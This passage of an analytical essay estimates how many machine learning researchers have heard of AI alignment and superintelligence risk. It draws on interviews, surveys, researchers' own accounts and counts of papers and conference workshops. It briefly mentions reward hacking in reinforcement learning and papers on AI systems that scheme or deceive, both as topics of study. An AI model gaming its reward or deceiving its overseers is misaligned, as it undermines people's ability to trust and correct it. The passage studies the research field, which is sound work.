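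The interviews also suggest a difference for the UK. Gates's project published the correlations between what interviewees had heard of and where they worked. Applying the formula that recovered the overall counts to these correlations shows that 6 of the 7 interviewees working in the UK had heard of AI alignment, against 34 of the other 89 (38%). This is plausible, since Bostrom's institute was at Oxford and DeepMind is in London. But with only seven people, the true share could be anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%. If two or three of the five interviewees whom Gates had chosen on recommendation worked in the UK, the result would be very weak evidence about the country.

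### Workplace

In 2019 industry researchers scored 0.09 points higher than academics. The standard error of that difference is √(0.07² + 0.11²), or 0.13, which gives a range from −0.17 to 0.35. The data are compatible with no difference or a small one in either direction. The calculation is slightly rough because at least ten people worked in both sectors and counted towards both means.

In Field's 2024 survey, 70% of academics were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, meaning that they had at most heard of the term, compared with 63% of the whole sample. It would be easy to conclude that people outside universities knew the term better. However, the whole sample includes the safety researchers, who made up 9.3% of it. If all of them knew the term, the share *y* of the remaining respondents who did not know it follows from

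0.663 × 70% + 0.093 × 0% + 0.244 × *y* = 63%,

where 0.663 is the academics' share of the sample and 0.244 is the share of industry staff and others. This gives *y* = 68%, almost the same as for academics. The safety researchers account for practically the whole gap.

The same calculation for "the AI alignment problem" gives the opposite result. Only 30% of academics were unfamiliar with it, compared with 33% of the whole sample, which implies that about half of the industry staff and others were unfamiliar with it. This second group had only about 21 people, so even a difference that large could be due to chance. People outside academia may also have known fewer academic terms of any kind. Empirical risk minimization, which has no connection with AI safety, was unfamiliar to 26% of academics and 43% of the whole sample.

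Gates's project did not publish a breakdown of awareness by sector, but it did correlate awareness with company size for the 27 interviewees in industry. Those at larger companies were somewhat less likely to have heard of both AI safety and AI alignment (correlation −0.31), though a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in nine.

"Industry" is probably too broad a category to be useful here. It includes both researchers at OpenAI, who could hardly have avoided hearing about alignment, and people who forecast demand for supermarket chains. None of the studies separates the leading AI companies from other employers.

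### Subfield

The team classified each interviewee's research area twice, once from what the person said in the interview and once from their website and Google Scholar profile. The two often differed. The table below uses the second classification, which the team thought was more accurate. The counts again come from the published correlations.

| Area | Term | Had heard of it | 95% range | Everyone else |
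| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | AI alignment | 9 of 9 (100%) | 66–100% | 31 of 87 (36%) |
| Reinforcement learning | AI alignment | 14 of 20 (70%) | 46–88% | 26 of 76 (34%) |
| Optimisation | AI alignment | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2–45% | 38 of 83 (46%) |
| Reinforcement learning | AI safety | 20 of 20 (100%) | 83–100% | 54 of 76 (71%) |
| Applications and data analysis | AI safety | 10 of 19 (53%) | 29–76% | 64 of 77 (83%) |

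The result for reinforcement learning makes sense because researchers in this subfield, who train systems by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, regularly run into reward hacking. The alignment problem is a more alarming version of this problem, which has already spoiled their experiments. The first classification gives nearly the same figures: all 16 reinforcement learning researchers had heard of AI safety, and 11 had heard of alignment.

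It is less obvious why everyone in inference, roughly the study of how to draw conclusions from data, had heard of alignment. Statistically, this is the strongest result in the table. Twelve research areas and two terms give 24 correlations, so about one should have had a *p*-value below 0.05 by chance alone, but five did. A common correction for making many comparisons divides 0.05 by 24, which lowers the threshold to about 0.002, and only the result for inference (*p* = 0.0001) passes. Even this result is less secure than it looks, because if all five of the recommended interviewees worked on inference, excluding them would leave only four people, all of whom had heard of alignment.

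The result for computer vision depends on which classification is used. Under the first, 8 of the 16 vision researchers had heard of AI safety, compared with 66 of the other 80 interviewees, and the project's report described vision researchers as the least likely to have heard of it. Under the second, the difference was too small to appear among the correlations with *p* below 0.05. Gates called the subfield analyses "chaotic" and advised readers not to trust them.

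Most of the other areas were also close enough to the average to stay off that list, but a group this small can differ a lot from the average and still be left off. Anywhere from 2 to 8 of the 12 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) could have heard of alignment without the area appearing on the list. The same is true for 4 to 10 of the 16 in mathematics or theory, and for 1 to 5 of the 8 in robotics.

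The project put 17 people in a category for AI safety and related work, including robustness, privacy, security, interpretability and fairness. That category is not on the list, but it would be if 11 of them had heard of alignment. So at most 10 had, and at least seven had not, even though their own research was on a neighbouring subject. This is good evidence that some of the people who called themselves very familiar with AI safety research in 2019 may not have known about alignment research at all.

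Larger surveys could settle much of this. In ESPAI, Grace's team also asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest. The team did not report the answers about past thought by area, but it put the anonymised data online, so others could do that analysis. With 2,778 respondents in 2023, the larger areas should have enough people for a meaningful comparison, though past thought is only a loose proxy for awareness.

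Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of a single subfield, computational linguistics, which had 327 participants from a target population of 6,323. But the result they cite is about opinions, so it can't be compared with the figures from Gates's interviews.

### Seniority

In Gates's interviews, people with more senior jobs were more likely to have heard of AI alignment. The project sorted job titles into four levels, and the published list of titles shows how many people were in each.

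| Level | Typical jobs | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Full and associate professors, senior research scientists, heads of research | 13 |
| 2 | Assistant professors, postdocs, research scientists | 26 |
| 3 | Doctoral students, engineers, research staff | 51 |
| 4 | Master's students and undergraduates | 7 |

Respondents in more senior jobs were more likely to have heard of alignment. The correlation between job level and having heard of it was −0.27, with lower level numbers meaning more senior jobs, though the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.07 to −0.45. The project did not publish the share at each level, but a correlation of about this size would arise if nearly 60% of people in the top two levels and about 30% of those in the bottom two had heard of alignment.

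The five recommended interviewees could account for some of this gap. If all five were senior and had heard of alignment, excluding them would shrink the gap by about a quarter.

Other measures of seniority don't clearly confirm the pattern. The project also recorded each person's h-index and years since starting a doctorate. Neither correlated with awareness strongly enough to be listed, which for samples of this size requires a correlation above roughly 0.2. The job levels are also rather crude. For example, they put a research manager on the same level as a doctoral student.

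If the pattern is real, the simplest explanation is that professors have had more years than students to hear a talk on alignment or have a colleague who works on it. The pattern may have changed since 2022, because someone who started a doctorate after the release of ChatGPT probably came across the word "alignment" in the first papers they read on language models, at least in its everyday engineering sense. But none of these studies has a separate figure for students. Field grouped respondents only by type of work.

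The 2019 survey provides little information about senior researchers, partly because Zhang's team did not publish familiarity scores by career stage. Respondents were also more junior than non-respondents, with a lower mean h-index (14.4 against 19.7) and a larger share of doctoral students (33% against 20%). When the team controlled for other characteristics, a low h-index still predicted responding, but being a student no longer clearly did. The survey seems to have mainly missed well-cited researchers, whatever their job title.

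The over-representation of doctoral students probably had little effect on the overall result. With a response rate of 17%, they made up about 0.17 × 33% + 0.83 × 20% = 22% of everyone invited, which is 11 percentage points below their share of respondents. If students were 20 points less likely than their seniors to have heard of some idea, the survey would have put the overall share too low by 0.11 × 20, or about 2 points. Non-response is a bigger problem for estimates about senior researchers, because the eminent people who answered a survey on AI governance may have been unusually interested in the subject, and there is no way to check.

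Opinions varied only modestly with seniority in the 2023 ESPAI. About 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from machines that outdo people at every task. The figure was 56% among respondents with more than 10,000 citations and 48% among those who had worked in their current area for at least 20 years.

### Interest in alignment is a separate matter

Gates wanted to know which researchers were worth approaching about alignment, and looked for characteristics that predicted sympathy with the arguments or willingness to work on the problem. These characteristics were different from the ones that predicted awareness.

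Neither h-index nor university rank was clearly related to whether Gates's interviewees had heard of alignment. Interviewees who accepted both of Gates's arguments about advanced AI did have higher h-indices on average than those who rejected at least one. They also tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of −0.37 among 67 academics, where a low number means a better rank). Interviewees who were willing to work on alignment had about the same h-indices as those who weren't. Gates found no effect of age on sympathy with the arguments, beyond a hint that people who rejected them were a couple of years younger.

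Academics seemed somewhat more willing than industry researchers to work on alignment. But in an analysis of the 2022 ESPAI that Gates cites, people in industry gave more weight to bad outcomes than academics did, as did people early in their careers.

People who had already heard of alignment were not much more willing to work on it than people who had not. Among those with an answer to both questions, 9 of the 25 who had heard of it were interested or already doing such research, compared with 7 of the 26 who had not. The 9 presumably include the three existing alignment researchers. Without those three, it was 6 of 22 compared with 7 of 26, or 27% in both groups.

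Four of the six NLP researchers with an answer were interested in alignment research, the highest share of any area, although more than 80% of the NLP researchers in the study had rejected at least one of the two arguments. Gates suspected that many interviewees were really saying whether they could fit a related project into their existing work. That is not difficult for someone who trains language models.

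Gates then planned to contact more researchers in inference and reinforcement learning, and fewer in optimisation and computer vision. This is sensible for a recruiter with limited time, because people in the first two areas were more sympathetic to the arguments. But most of them had already heard of alignment, while hardly anyone in optimisation had. If other recruiters made the same choice, outreach since 2022 will have widened the differences between subfields.

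## First-hand accounts from researchers and recruiters

People who have spent years discussing superintelligence risk with machine learning researchers mostly describe colleagues who had not heard of the research or thought it slightly disreputable. Accounts from around the end of 2025 describe the subject as much more popular. None of these people took a proper sample of their colleagues, and most wanted the field to grow, so their accounts can't replace survey percentages. The accounts are more useful for explaining why a researcher could know about this work for years and do nothing about it. Yoshua Bengio, for example, read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 but didn't change the direction of his own work until 2023.

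### Prominent researchers in 2015

*The Doomsday Invention* (2015), The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, reported that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or thought they distracted from the technology's nearer benefits and moral dilemmas. One reason was that AI systems at the time could barely guide a robot to open a door.

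Researchers who found Bostrom's ideas implausible must have encountered them in some form, so their reactions are decent evidence that well-known researchers had heard of the ideas by late 2015. Elon Musk and Bill Gates were recommending his book by then. These reactions are poor evidence about anyone else. Magazine writers look for eminent people with opinions, so they would not have quoted a doctoral student who had never heard of Bostrom. They may also explain an argument to people before asking what they think of it.

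### Two impressions from 2022

Vael Gates commented under the first transcripts from the 2022 interviews that most interviewees hadn't heard of AI alignment or thought much about the future beyond 50 years. Gates thought such conversations were worthwhile and hoped someone else would continue them.

Gates's impression that most researchers hadn't heard of alignment is a rare one that can be checked against a later survey. It was right by a modest margin, since 41% of respondents had heard of alignment. It would have been wrong about "AI safety", which 76% had heard of. The check isn't fully independent, because Gates also helped classify the survey answers.

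The other half of the remark fits the draft quantitative analysis of the 97 interviews. Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that humanity would eventually build advanced AI. Of those, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years, and 18% in more than 200 years (some gave more than one answer). For many of them, the danger was so far off that they had little reason to think about it.

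Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a harsher account the same year, based on his own experience in the machine learning community since about 2016. He called "safety" and "value alignment" "generally toxic words", and said researchers often derided talk of superintelligence as unserious or as science fiction. He said they disliked discussing even artificial general intelligence, because the field had promised it before and failed to deliver, much as physicists had with nuclear fusion. He found companies a little more tolerant of the subject than universities. He put some of the blame on safety researchers, who in his view complained a lot and had produced little good work.

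Hendrycks had a reason to stress how badly the existing approach had been received. He was advising people who wanted to reduce existential risk, and he wanted them to do experimental work that mainstream researchers would respect.

One reader objected that the 2016 ESPAI had found a good deal of sympathy for Russell's argument. Hendrycks's co-author replied that surveys don't always capture how people feel about a research area or its researchers. People can agree that an argument points to an important problem without thinking that people should work on it now, and over 60% of the respondents had rated Russell's problem as a low present concern.

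The first part of this reply is convincing. An anonymous survey lets researchers express a view they might be embarrassed to share with colleagues. Many could have taken the argument seriously in private while assuming that everyone else would laugh at it. AI Impacts had raised a related doubt when it published the 2016 results, writing that it is hard to tell "a loud minority" from "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg" by what researchers say in public.

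The 60% is weaker support because the question was how valuable it was to work on Russell's problem compared with other problems in AI. People who work on other problems will often think those more valuable, without despising anyone who disagrees. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, more than two-thirds of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, up from about half in 2016, which favours the objector. But that question defined safety broadly, and Hendrycks had said that safety, meaning robustness and reliability, was becoming respectable.

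People must know a word to find it toxic, so Hendrycks's account implies wider awareness than Gates found. The two may have met different people. Hendrycks did his doctorate at Berkeley, the home of Russell's research centre, where colleagues had more chances than most to hear about the subject and form a low opinion of it.

Stigma can also keep people from hearing about the risk. In 2021 Hendrycks and three colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda for academics. Hendrycks and his co-author later explained that many academics would not have welcomed a long discussion of human extinction and similar disasters. A reader could therefore learn a lot about the technical problems from the agenda but little about the catastrophe Hendrycks hoped to prevent.

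### A hundred conversations in Germany

The most detailed account from a recruiter is *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022). Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety over several years, depending on what one counts, mostly with other doctoral students. He also gave talks, helped start a reading group, and took a poster to two gatherings of about 150 and 200 doctoral students in machine learning. He did this work without funding because he thought the risk was real. Parts of the European research community came to know him as "the AI safety guy".

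Hobbhahn advised others to expect that their listeners had never heard of alignment. He wrote that for many people, the conversation would be "literally the first five minutes in their lives thinking about it". Those who recognised "AI safety" often took it to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. They found deliberate misuse, such as a government using AI for surveillance, much easier to believe in than a powerful system doing unintended harm. Many had a strong intuition that AI is just a tool and will do what people want.

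These conversations probably overstate ignorance. The poster's title was "AI safety introduction - questions welcome", which is an invitation to people who don't know the subject. Suppose that 40% of the students at a meeting had heard of alignment, and that those who hadn't were twice as likely to stop and talk. The share of visitors who had heard of it would be

0.4 / (0.4 + 2 × 0.6) = 25%.

Surveys about AI safety may have the opposite bias. Hobbhahn also didn't talk to anyone who saw the word "safety" and kept walking, so he will have met less hostility than there was.

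Most people Hobbhahn spoke to disliked alarm, and were less likely to take him seriously if he began with human extinction. Some suspected a version of Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action by pointing to a tiny chance of an enormous harm. Hobbhahn sympathised, writing that he reacts the same way to claims that fertiliser or nuclear power plants will end civilisation, because he can't picture how it would happen. He had more success starting with technical problems, such as the difficulty of understanding what happens inside a neural network, and many conversations still turned to extinction after half an hour.

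Postdocs and professors were the quickest to dismiss him, although he had spoken to only a handful. He offered three possible reasons: their standing depended on their current field, they had far more experience than he did, and they had lived through earlier waves of hype. In Gates's interviews, senior researchers were more likely than junior ones to have heard of alignment. Both findings could be true if senior researchers had more time to hear about the field and to decide against it.

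Doctoral students had a more practical worry, because they needed publications and knew that other academics often saw AI safety as "not serious" or "too abstract". Many asked how they could contribute, but were often more interested in describing their existing topic as safety research than in changing it. Hobbhahn admitted to having done this himself. This habit may have raised some of the familiarity scores in the 2019 survey.

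Even people who agreed that the problem was very serious rarely changed what they did. Hobbhahn eventually stopped trying to convert anyone and settled for explaining why some people work on the problem. A university teacher who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 academics over six years replied that almost all of Hobbhahn's account sounded familiar.

Hobbhahn thought the conversations had become much easier over about three years. Better AI systems had made the dangers easier to imagine, and respected academics had begun to work on them. Some of the change may have come from Hobbhahn himself, since he had become a doctoral student and had more practice. About a year after publishing the essay, he reported that people were much more receptive, but by then he was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and campaign groups.

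### From hearing to taking seriously

In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that reading and evaluating a preprint of *Human Compatible* had made him more aware that people might lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument intellectually, but had "not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career.

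He therefore kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately. He believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would benefit greatly long before then. He also thought human-level AI would probably work so differently from existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. He thought it was good that some people studied AI safety.

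By 2020, Bengio knew the worry, the central argument and at least one person working on it, and had read a book on the subject, so any survey of awareness would have counted him as aware. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and over the winter and spring he shortened his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

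About four years passed between the book and the change of course. The gap may have been longer, since Bengio says in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in "the topic" for about a decade. However, he then mentions discrimination and the concentration of power, so he may have meant the harms of AI in general.

Bengio thinks part of the delay was psychological. He had been doing research since 1986 and had built his identity around being useful to society, and it is painful to suspect that one's work could be greatly destructive. He warns that people on both sides, himself included, may be rationalising, and he does not use this explanation to dismiss those who remain unconvinced.

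Geoffrey Hinton told an interviewer in 2023, in remarks reported by The Decoder, that "a few people believed" AI could become smarter than people, but that he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more. In BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he dated his change of mind to spring 2023. In a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that others had recognised the risk 20 years earlier and that he had been slow to do so, because neural networks had been so primitive that worrying about them outsmarting people seemed silly. He doesn't say in any of these interviews when he first heard the arguments, so the time between hearing them and changing his mind is unknown.

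Both men say they had thought the danger was too far away to matter to their work. Similarly, Hobbhahn had the impression that the senior academics he met who took safety seriously tended to be the ones who expected AI to transform the world soon. He warned that he had met too few to generalise. If the pattern is real, a more capable language model would do more to win over researchers who think the danger is distant than a better explanation of the alignment problem would.

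These accounts can also become simpler than the events they describe as people remember and retell them. BNN Bloomberg reported on 14 June 2024 that Hinton had resigned from Google so that he could speak more freely about existential risk. On the same day, he told interviewers at the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he had left because he was old, and had used the opportunity to warn people.

He also told them that he concentrated on the existential threat because many people were calling it science fiction, although they recognised AI's other dangers. He said this dismissal came mainly from supporters of older AI methods who thought that language models didn't understand anything. A researcher who calls the threat science fiction has heard of some worry about machines taking over, but perhaps only the version in films. A yes-or-no question about awareness wouldn't distinguish that researcher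 from one who had read Russell and disagreed.

Hinton has come to worry about superintelligence, but he said that "even I find it very hard to take it seriously", according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*.

### Accounts from 2024 to 2026

In late 2024 Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, was arguing with friends about how unusual their circle was, and claimed that half the people at NeurIPS wouldn't know what AGI was. According to his account in *My hobby*, he tested this by stopping people in the conference hall and asking what the letters stood for. Of the 38 who answered, 24 (63%) knew. Some of the others guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one suggested something to do with Amazon.

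The abbreviation AGI appears constantly in writing on superintelligence risk, so people who couldn't expand it had probably read little or none of that writing. The 63% who could may not have read any, because AGI was also in the newspapers. The sample was only 38 people, so the true share could be anywhere from just under half to nearly four-fifths. Conference crowds also include non-researchers. Gao excluded two people who said they knew the answer but walked off when he asked for it, though counting them as correct would raise the result only to 65%.

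One reader, who had started a doctorate in 2016, found the result implausible and would have expected at least 95%. Gao had guessed 50%. Two people who know the field disagreed this much about how many of their colleagues recognise its most famous abbreviation, so casual impressions of how many have heard of alignment deserve little weight.

Gao's result spread because it surprised many people online and because the Amazon answer is funny. If he had found that 37 of 38 people knew the term, hardly anyone would have repeated it. Recruiters' stories spread for the same reason, since a professor who has never heard of alignment makes a better anecdote than one who has read two papers on it and has no strong opinion.

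Around the same time, a reader who seemed to work in machine learning commented on Hobbhahn's essay. They had searched for terms used by safety researchers and found them only on LessWrong and blogs. They said some professors were puzzled that safety researchers seemed unconnected with closely related academic papers. But the reader thought things were improving, and had noticed many more submissions on existential risk when reviewing for a recent conference.

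Two academics describe a bigger change in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article from around the end of 2025. David Krueger, an AI professor at Montreal who works on safety, said that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their wariness to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Hobbhahn made a similar comparison in 2022, warning that a pushy explanation of AI safety can feel like a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses.

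Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students. One training programme that pairs newcomers with safety researchers received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier. Most researchers in Saphra's own area, interpretability, have probably heard of AI safety by now. But interpretability is unusually close to safety research, and a professor of optimisation might report less interest among students.

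Researchers can join a popular field without knowing what worried its founders. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and a co-author joked about why academics were taking up one fashionable branch of interpretability: students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and "There is free pizza." Someone who joined for those reasons might know no more about superintelligence than Hobbhahn's doctoral students who relabelled their projects.

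Transformer has a stake in the subject, since its main funder also pays for much of the safety research it covers. It describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where safety researchers and company employees are often friends, housemates or partners. People in those circles publish many of the accounts that others read, and they can easily assume the whole profession knows what everyone around them knows. Researchers in other places have fewer chances to correct them, and none of the first-hand accounts here describes colleagues in China.

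## Indirect evidence from publications, conferences and public statements

Safety papers made up about 8% of papers accepted at leading machine learning conferences in 2026, up from 0.3% in 2019. In October 2025, more than a thousand experts and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and in September 2026 the White House put "Super Intelligence" in the title of an agreement with AI companies. Most working machine learning researchers must by now have heard of concerns about very capable AI. It is much less clear how many know of the research on superintelligence risk, because people can write a safety paper or sign an open letter without having come across it.

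### Why this evidence gives only a lower limit

Someone who publishes on AI alignment, cites work on it or signs a statement about it must have heard of the subject. Others may have heard of it but done none of these things because they disagree with it, work on something else or never saw the statement. If *S* out of *N* researchers have done at least one of these things, the share who have heard of the subject is between *S*/*N* and 100%.

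Such a limit can be far below the true figure. In Gates's interviews, 41% had heard of alignment, but only three of the 97 interviewees said they were already doing alignment research. Counting only those three would have shown only that awareness was at least 3%.

The limit also fails if people can leave the trace without having heard of the field. Many counts of "AI safety" papers include work on mislabelled training data. Researchers who write such papers belong in *S* only if they have heard of research on superintelligence risk, and a count of papers can't show that.

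### Safety papers as a share of AI research

The widest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a machine learning model trained to identify AI safety articles in a very large collection of academic work, and found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. The annual number of AI safety articles grew by 312% over that period, but safety still made up about 2% of all AI research.

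Even 2% is generous, because it rests on a very broad definition of AI safety. ETO's *how we define ai safety tools* explains that the team had to create its own definition because the subject has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the main research repositories. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, lists some of the clusters of papers that this definition captured, including data poisoning, gender bias and algorithmic fairness.

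The average safety article in ETO's data had 28 citations, against 16 for the average AI article. This is weak evidence that the rest of the discipline reads safety research closely, because safety authors may be citing one another, a few famous papers can raise an average, and some of those may be about fairness rather than superintelligence risk.

ETO's figures partly fill a gap in the surveys, which reached hardly anyone working in China. Authors at Chinese institutions contributed to 12% of the safety articles, compared with 30% for American institutions, and Tsinghua University in Beijing was the fifth-largest producer. Chinese authors were less prominent in safety than in AI research generally, although ETO left out articles published only in Chinese. Many researchers in China therefore knew of AI safety in the broad sense by 2023.

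For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. Some of the safety terms come from the literature on superintelligence, such as "corrigibility" (an AI system's willingness to accept correction), "shutdown problem" and "loss of control".

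This left 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms and 609 that matched both lists, together 3.4% of the collection. The data stop before the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, so they exclude some of the recent growth.

A newer count covers the 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract. The count defined safety more narrowly than ETO did, putting work on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability into separate classes. Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

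At these shares, a conference-goer who looked at 30 accepted papers picked at random would have had about a 10% chance of seeing at least one about safety in 2019 (1 − (1 − 0.0033)³⁰) and a 93% chance in 2026. Researchers don't choose their reading at random, though, and someone who works on weather forecasting could still miss every safety paper.

Any safety papers they saw were probably not explicitly about superintelligence. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were on interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Only 34 of the 2,328 were mainly about AI systems that scheme or deceive. Some interpretability researchers took up the subject because they fear losing control of advanced AI, but a reader can't always tell that from an abstract.

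Most new safety papers now come from people outside the community that started the field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a visible link to an organisation or funder dedicated to AI safety. In 2026, 150 of the 954 with available full text did, or 16%. The search missed some links, but not enough to explain the drop. This shift is strong evidence that the topic has spread, but weaker evidence that its history and central argument have spread with it.

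Older reviews place the start of the growth a little earlier. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a marked rise in research from 2015. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found increasing growth from 2016, with much of the literature about safe reinforcement learning. That focus fits Gates's interviews, in which all 20 reinforcement learning researchers had heard of AI safety.

### Why shares matter more than counts

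The number of safety papers can rise steeply while safety becomes a smaller part of what researchers read. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post their papers, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. A subject whose monthly papers doubled in those two years would have kept about the same share of submissions.

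Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same period (Avasthi, 2026), while the server's other categories roughly doubled (闻乐, 2026). A topic in AI therefore had to grow faster than one in another field to keep its share of papers. If the AI category received 2,000 papers a month in 2024, 100 of them (5%) on safety, and safety papers then doubled while the category grew sixfold, 200 of 12,000 papers (1.7%) would now be on safety. A person browsing the category would come across safety research a third as often.

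Paper counts are also becoming a less reliable guide to how many people have heard of the research. Boboris writes that submissions per author to repositories are rising sharply, partly because of AI tools. If the same 500 people write twice as many safety papers, the count doubles without anyone new having heard of the research. Dividing by the total number of papers corrects for this only if output per author has grown equally among safety researchers and everyone else. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month, which will make later counts hard to compare with earlier ones.

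### Who writes with whom

Ideas spread between co-authors, so a co-authorship network might show whether safety researchers are cut off from the rest of machine learning. Roytburg and Miller built one, but they compared safety researchers only with AI ethics researchers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two relevant papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same group.

The split is probably less severe than this suggests. About half of those authors (2,328) had matched both safety and ethics terms across their papers, but Roytburg and Miller seem to have calculated the 83.1% as if everyone belonged to one side or the other. Let *a* be the number of collaborations within safety, *b* the number within ethics and *c* the number between them. The paper reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, so *a*/(*a* + *c*) = 0.735 and *a* =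 2.77*c*. The figure for ethics was 68.2%, which gives *b* = 2.14*c*. With only these two groups, the overall share is (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*) = 83.1%, the same as the published figure. Roytburg and Miller must therefore either have left out the mixed authors or assigned each one to a side.

They also found a less dramatic result: chains of at most five co-authorship links connect 16.9% of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random. The separation is real but moderate, and an ethics researcher at these conferences has probably at least heard of AI safety.

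Comparing safety authors with people who work on, say, optimisation or computer vision would be more useful for estimating awareness, but there seems to be no such study of either co-authorship or citations.

### Conference programmes

The main conferences have one-day workshops attached to them, and the organisers' announcements give the workshops' titles. ICLR held its 2026 workshops in April. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) lists those ICML held in July. NeurIPS (2026) has announced workshops in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta for 11 to 13 December.

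| Conference in 2026 | Valid proposals | Workshops accepted | "Safety" in title | "Superintelligence" in title |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR | 135 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| ICML | 247 | 44 | 2 | 0 |
| NeurIPS | 454 | 102 | 2 | 0 |

One of the two at each conference is from the same series, on the safety and security of AI agents. One of the others is about child safety. The only title containing "extinction", at NeurIPS, is a question about the future of science.

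These numbers would understate interest in safety even if titles showed perfectly what workshops cover, because organisers want variety. Neu and Paquette received at least 60 proposals with some version of "agentic AI" in the title and accepted only a handful, to leave space for other topics. Several workshops without "safety" in their titles also cover related topics, including the ICML workshops on mechanistic interpretability and on technical AI governance.

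Two of the ICLR workshops come closer to superintelligence and show how a researcher can encounter the idea without encountering research on its risks. One was on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and then use the improvements to improve further. I. J. Good based his speculation about machines smarter than people on this process, and many safety researchers consider it one of the main dangers. The workshop's abstract is mostly about how to make self-improvement work and only briefly mentions governing it. The other workshop was on science and society after the arrival of AGI. Its organisers took reliability as given, asking what would follow if AGI became "ubiquitous, reliable, and affordable".

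The word "alignment" needs even more care. ICLR's workshop on "representational alignment" was about how closely the inner workings of artificial neural networks resemble one another and those of brains. Its organisers counted 688 submissions on the subject to ICLR 2026, up from 303 two years earlier, and these need not have anything to do with human values. An older use of the word appears in a translation paper that ICLR honoured in 2025, in which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio taught a network to "align" words in a sentence with words in its translation. Bengio began to work on alignment with human values years later.

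ICLR's submission categories can't show how many papers are about safety. In its list of topics for 2026 submissions, ICLR grouped safety with fairness and privacy under "societal considerations", and it has kept the wording for 2027. A safety researcher who studies the inside of neural networks might well choose "visualization or interpretation of learned representations" instead.

Invited talks reach a much larger audience than workshops, but there are so few that one or two choices of speaker can change how much attention safety appears to get. Two of ICLR's six keynote speakers in 2025, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, spoke about building safe AI, mainly in relation to misuse and deliberate attacks. A third, Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind, began his abstract with the pursuit of "Artificial Superintelligence" as a goal. A year later, the speakers announced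 by ICLR (2026) had subjects such as black holes, infant learning and helpful robots. None of their titles or abstracts was about safety, although the share of safety papers rose over the same year.

The organisers of ICML (2026) named "AI safety and ethics" among the areas of their six speakers. They invited Verena Rieser, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, co-author of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan knows the arguments about superintelligence well and rejects much of the framing. NeurIPS's *2025 Invited Speaker Lineup Announced* (2025) mentions "AI and society" but not safety. In its October newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) described the themes of this year's 13 talks, which included the ethical, social and environmental impact of AI but not safety.

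FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, makes the most direct attempt to bring the research to conference authors by holding workshops just before major conferences. Its San Diego Alignment Workshop took place on 1 and 2 December 2025, immediately before NeurIPS, and its Seoul Alignment Workshop on 6 July 2026, the day before ICML's main programme began. The Seoul workshop was explicitly about the risks of AGI, and one of the two members of its programme committee was from Fudan University in Shanghai. People who attend these workshops learn of the field if they hadn't already, but they chose to come, so they may not be typical of conference authors.

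### Three public statements

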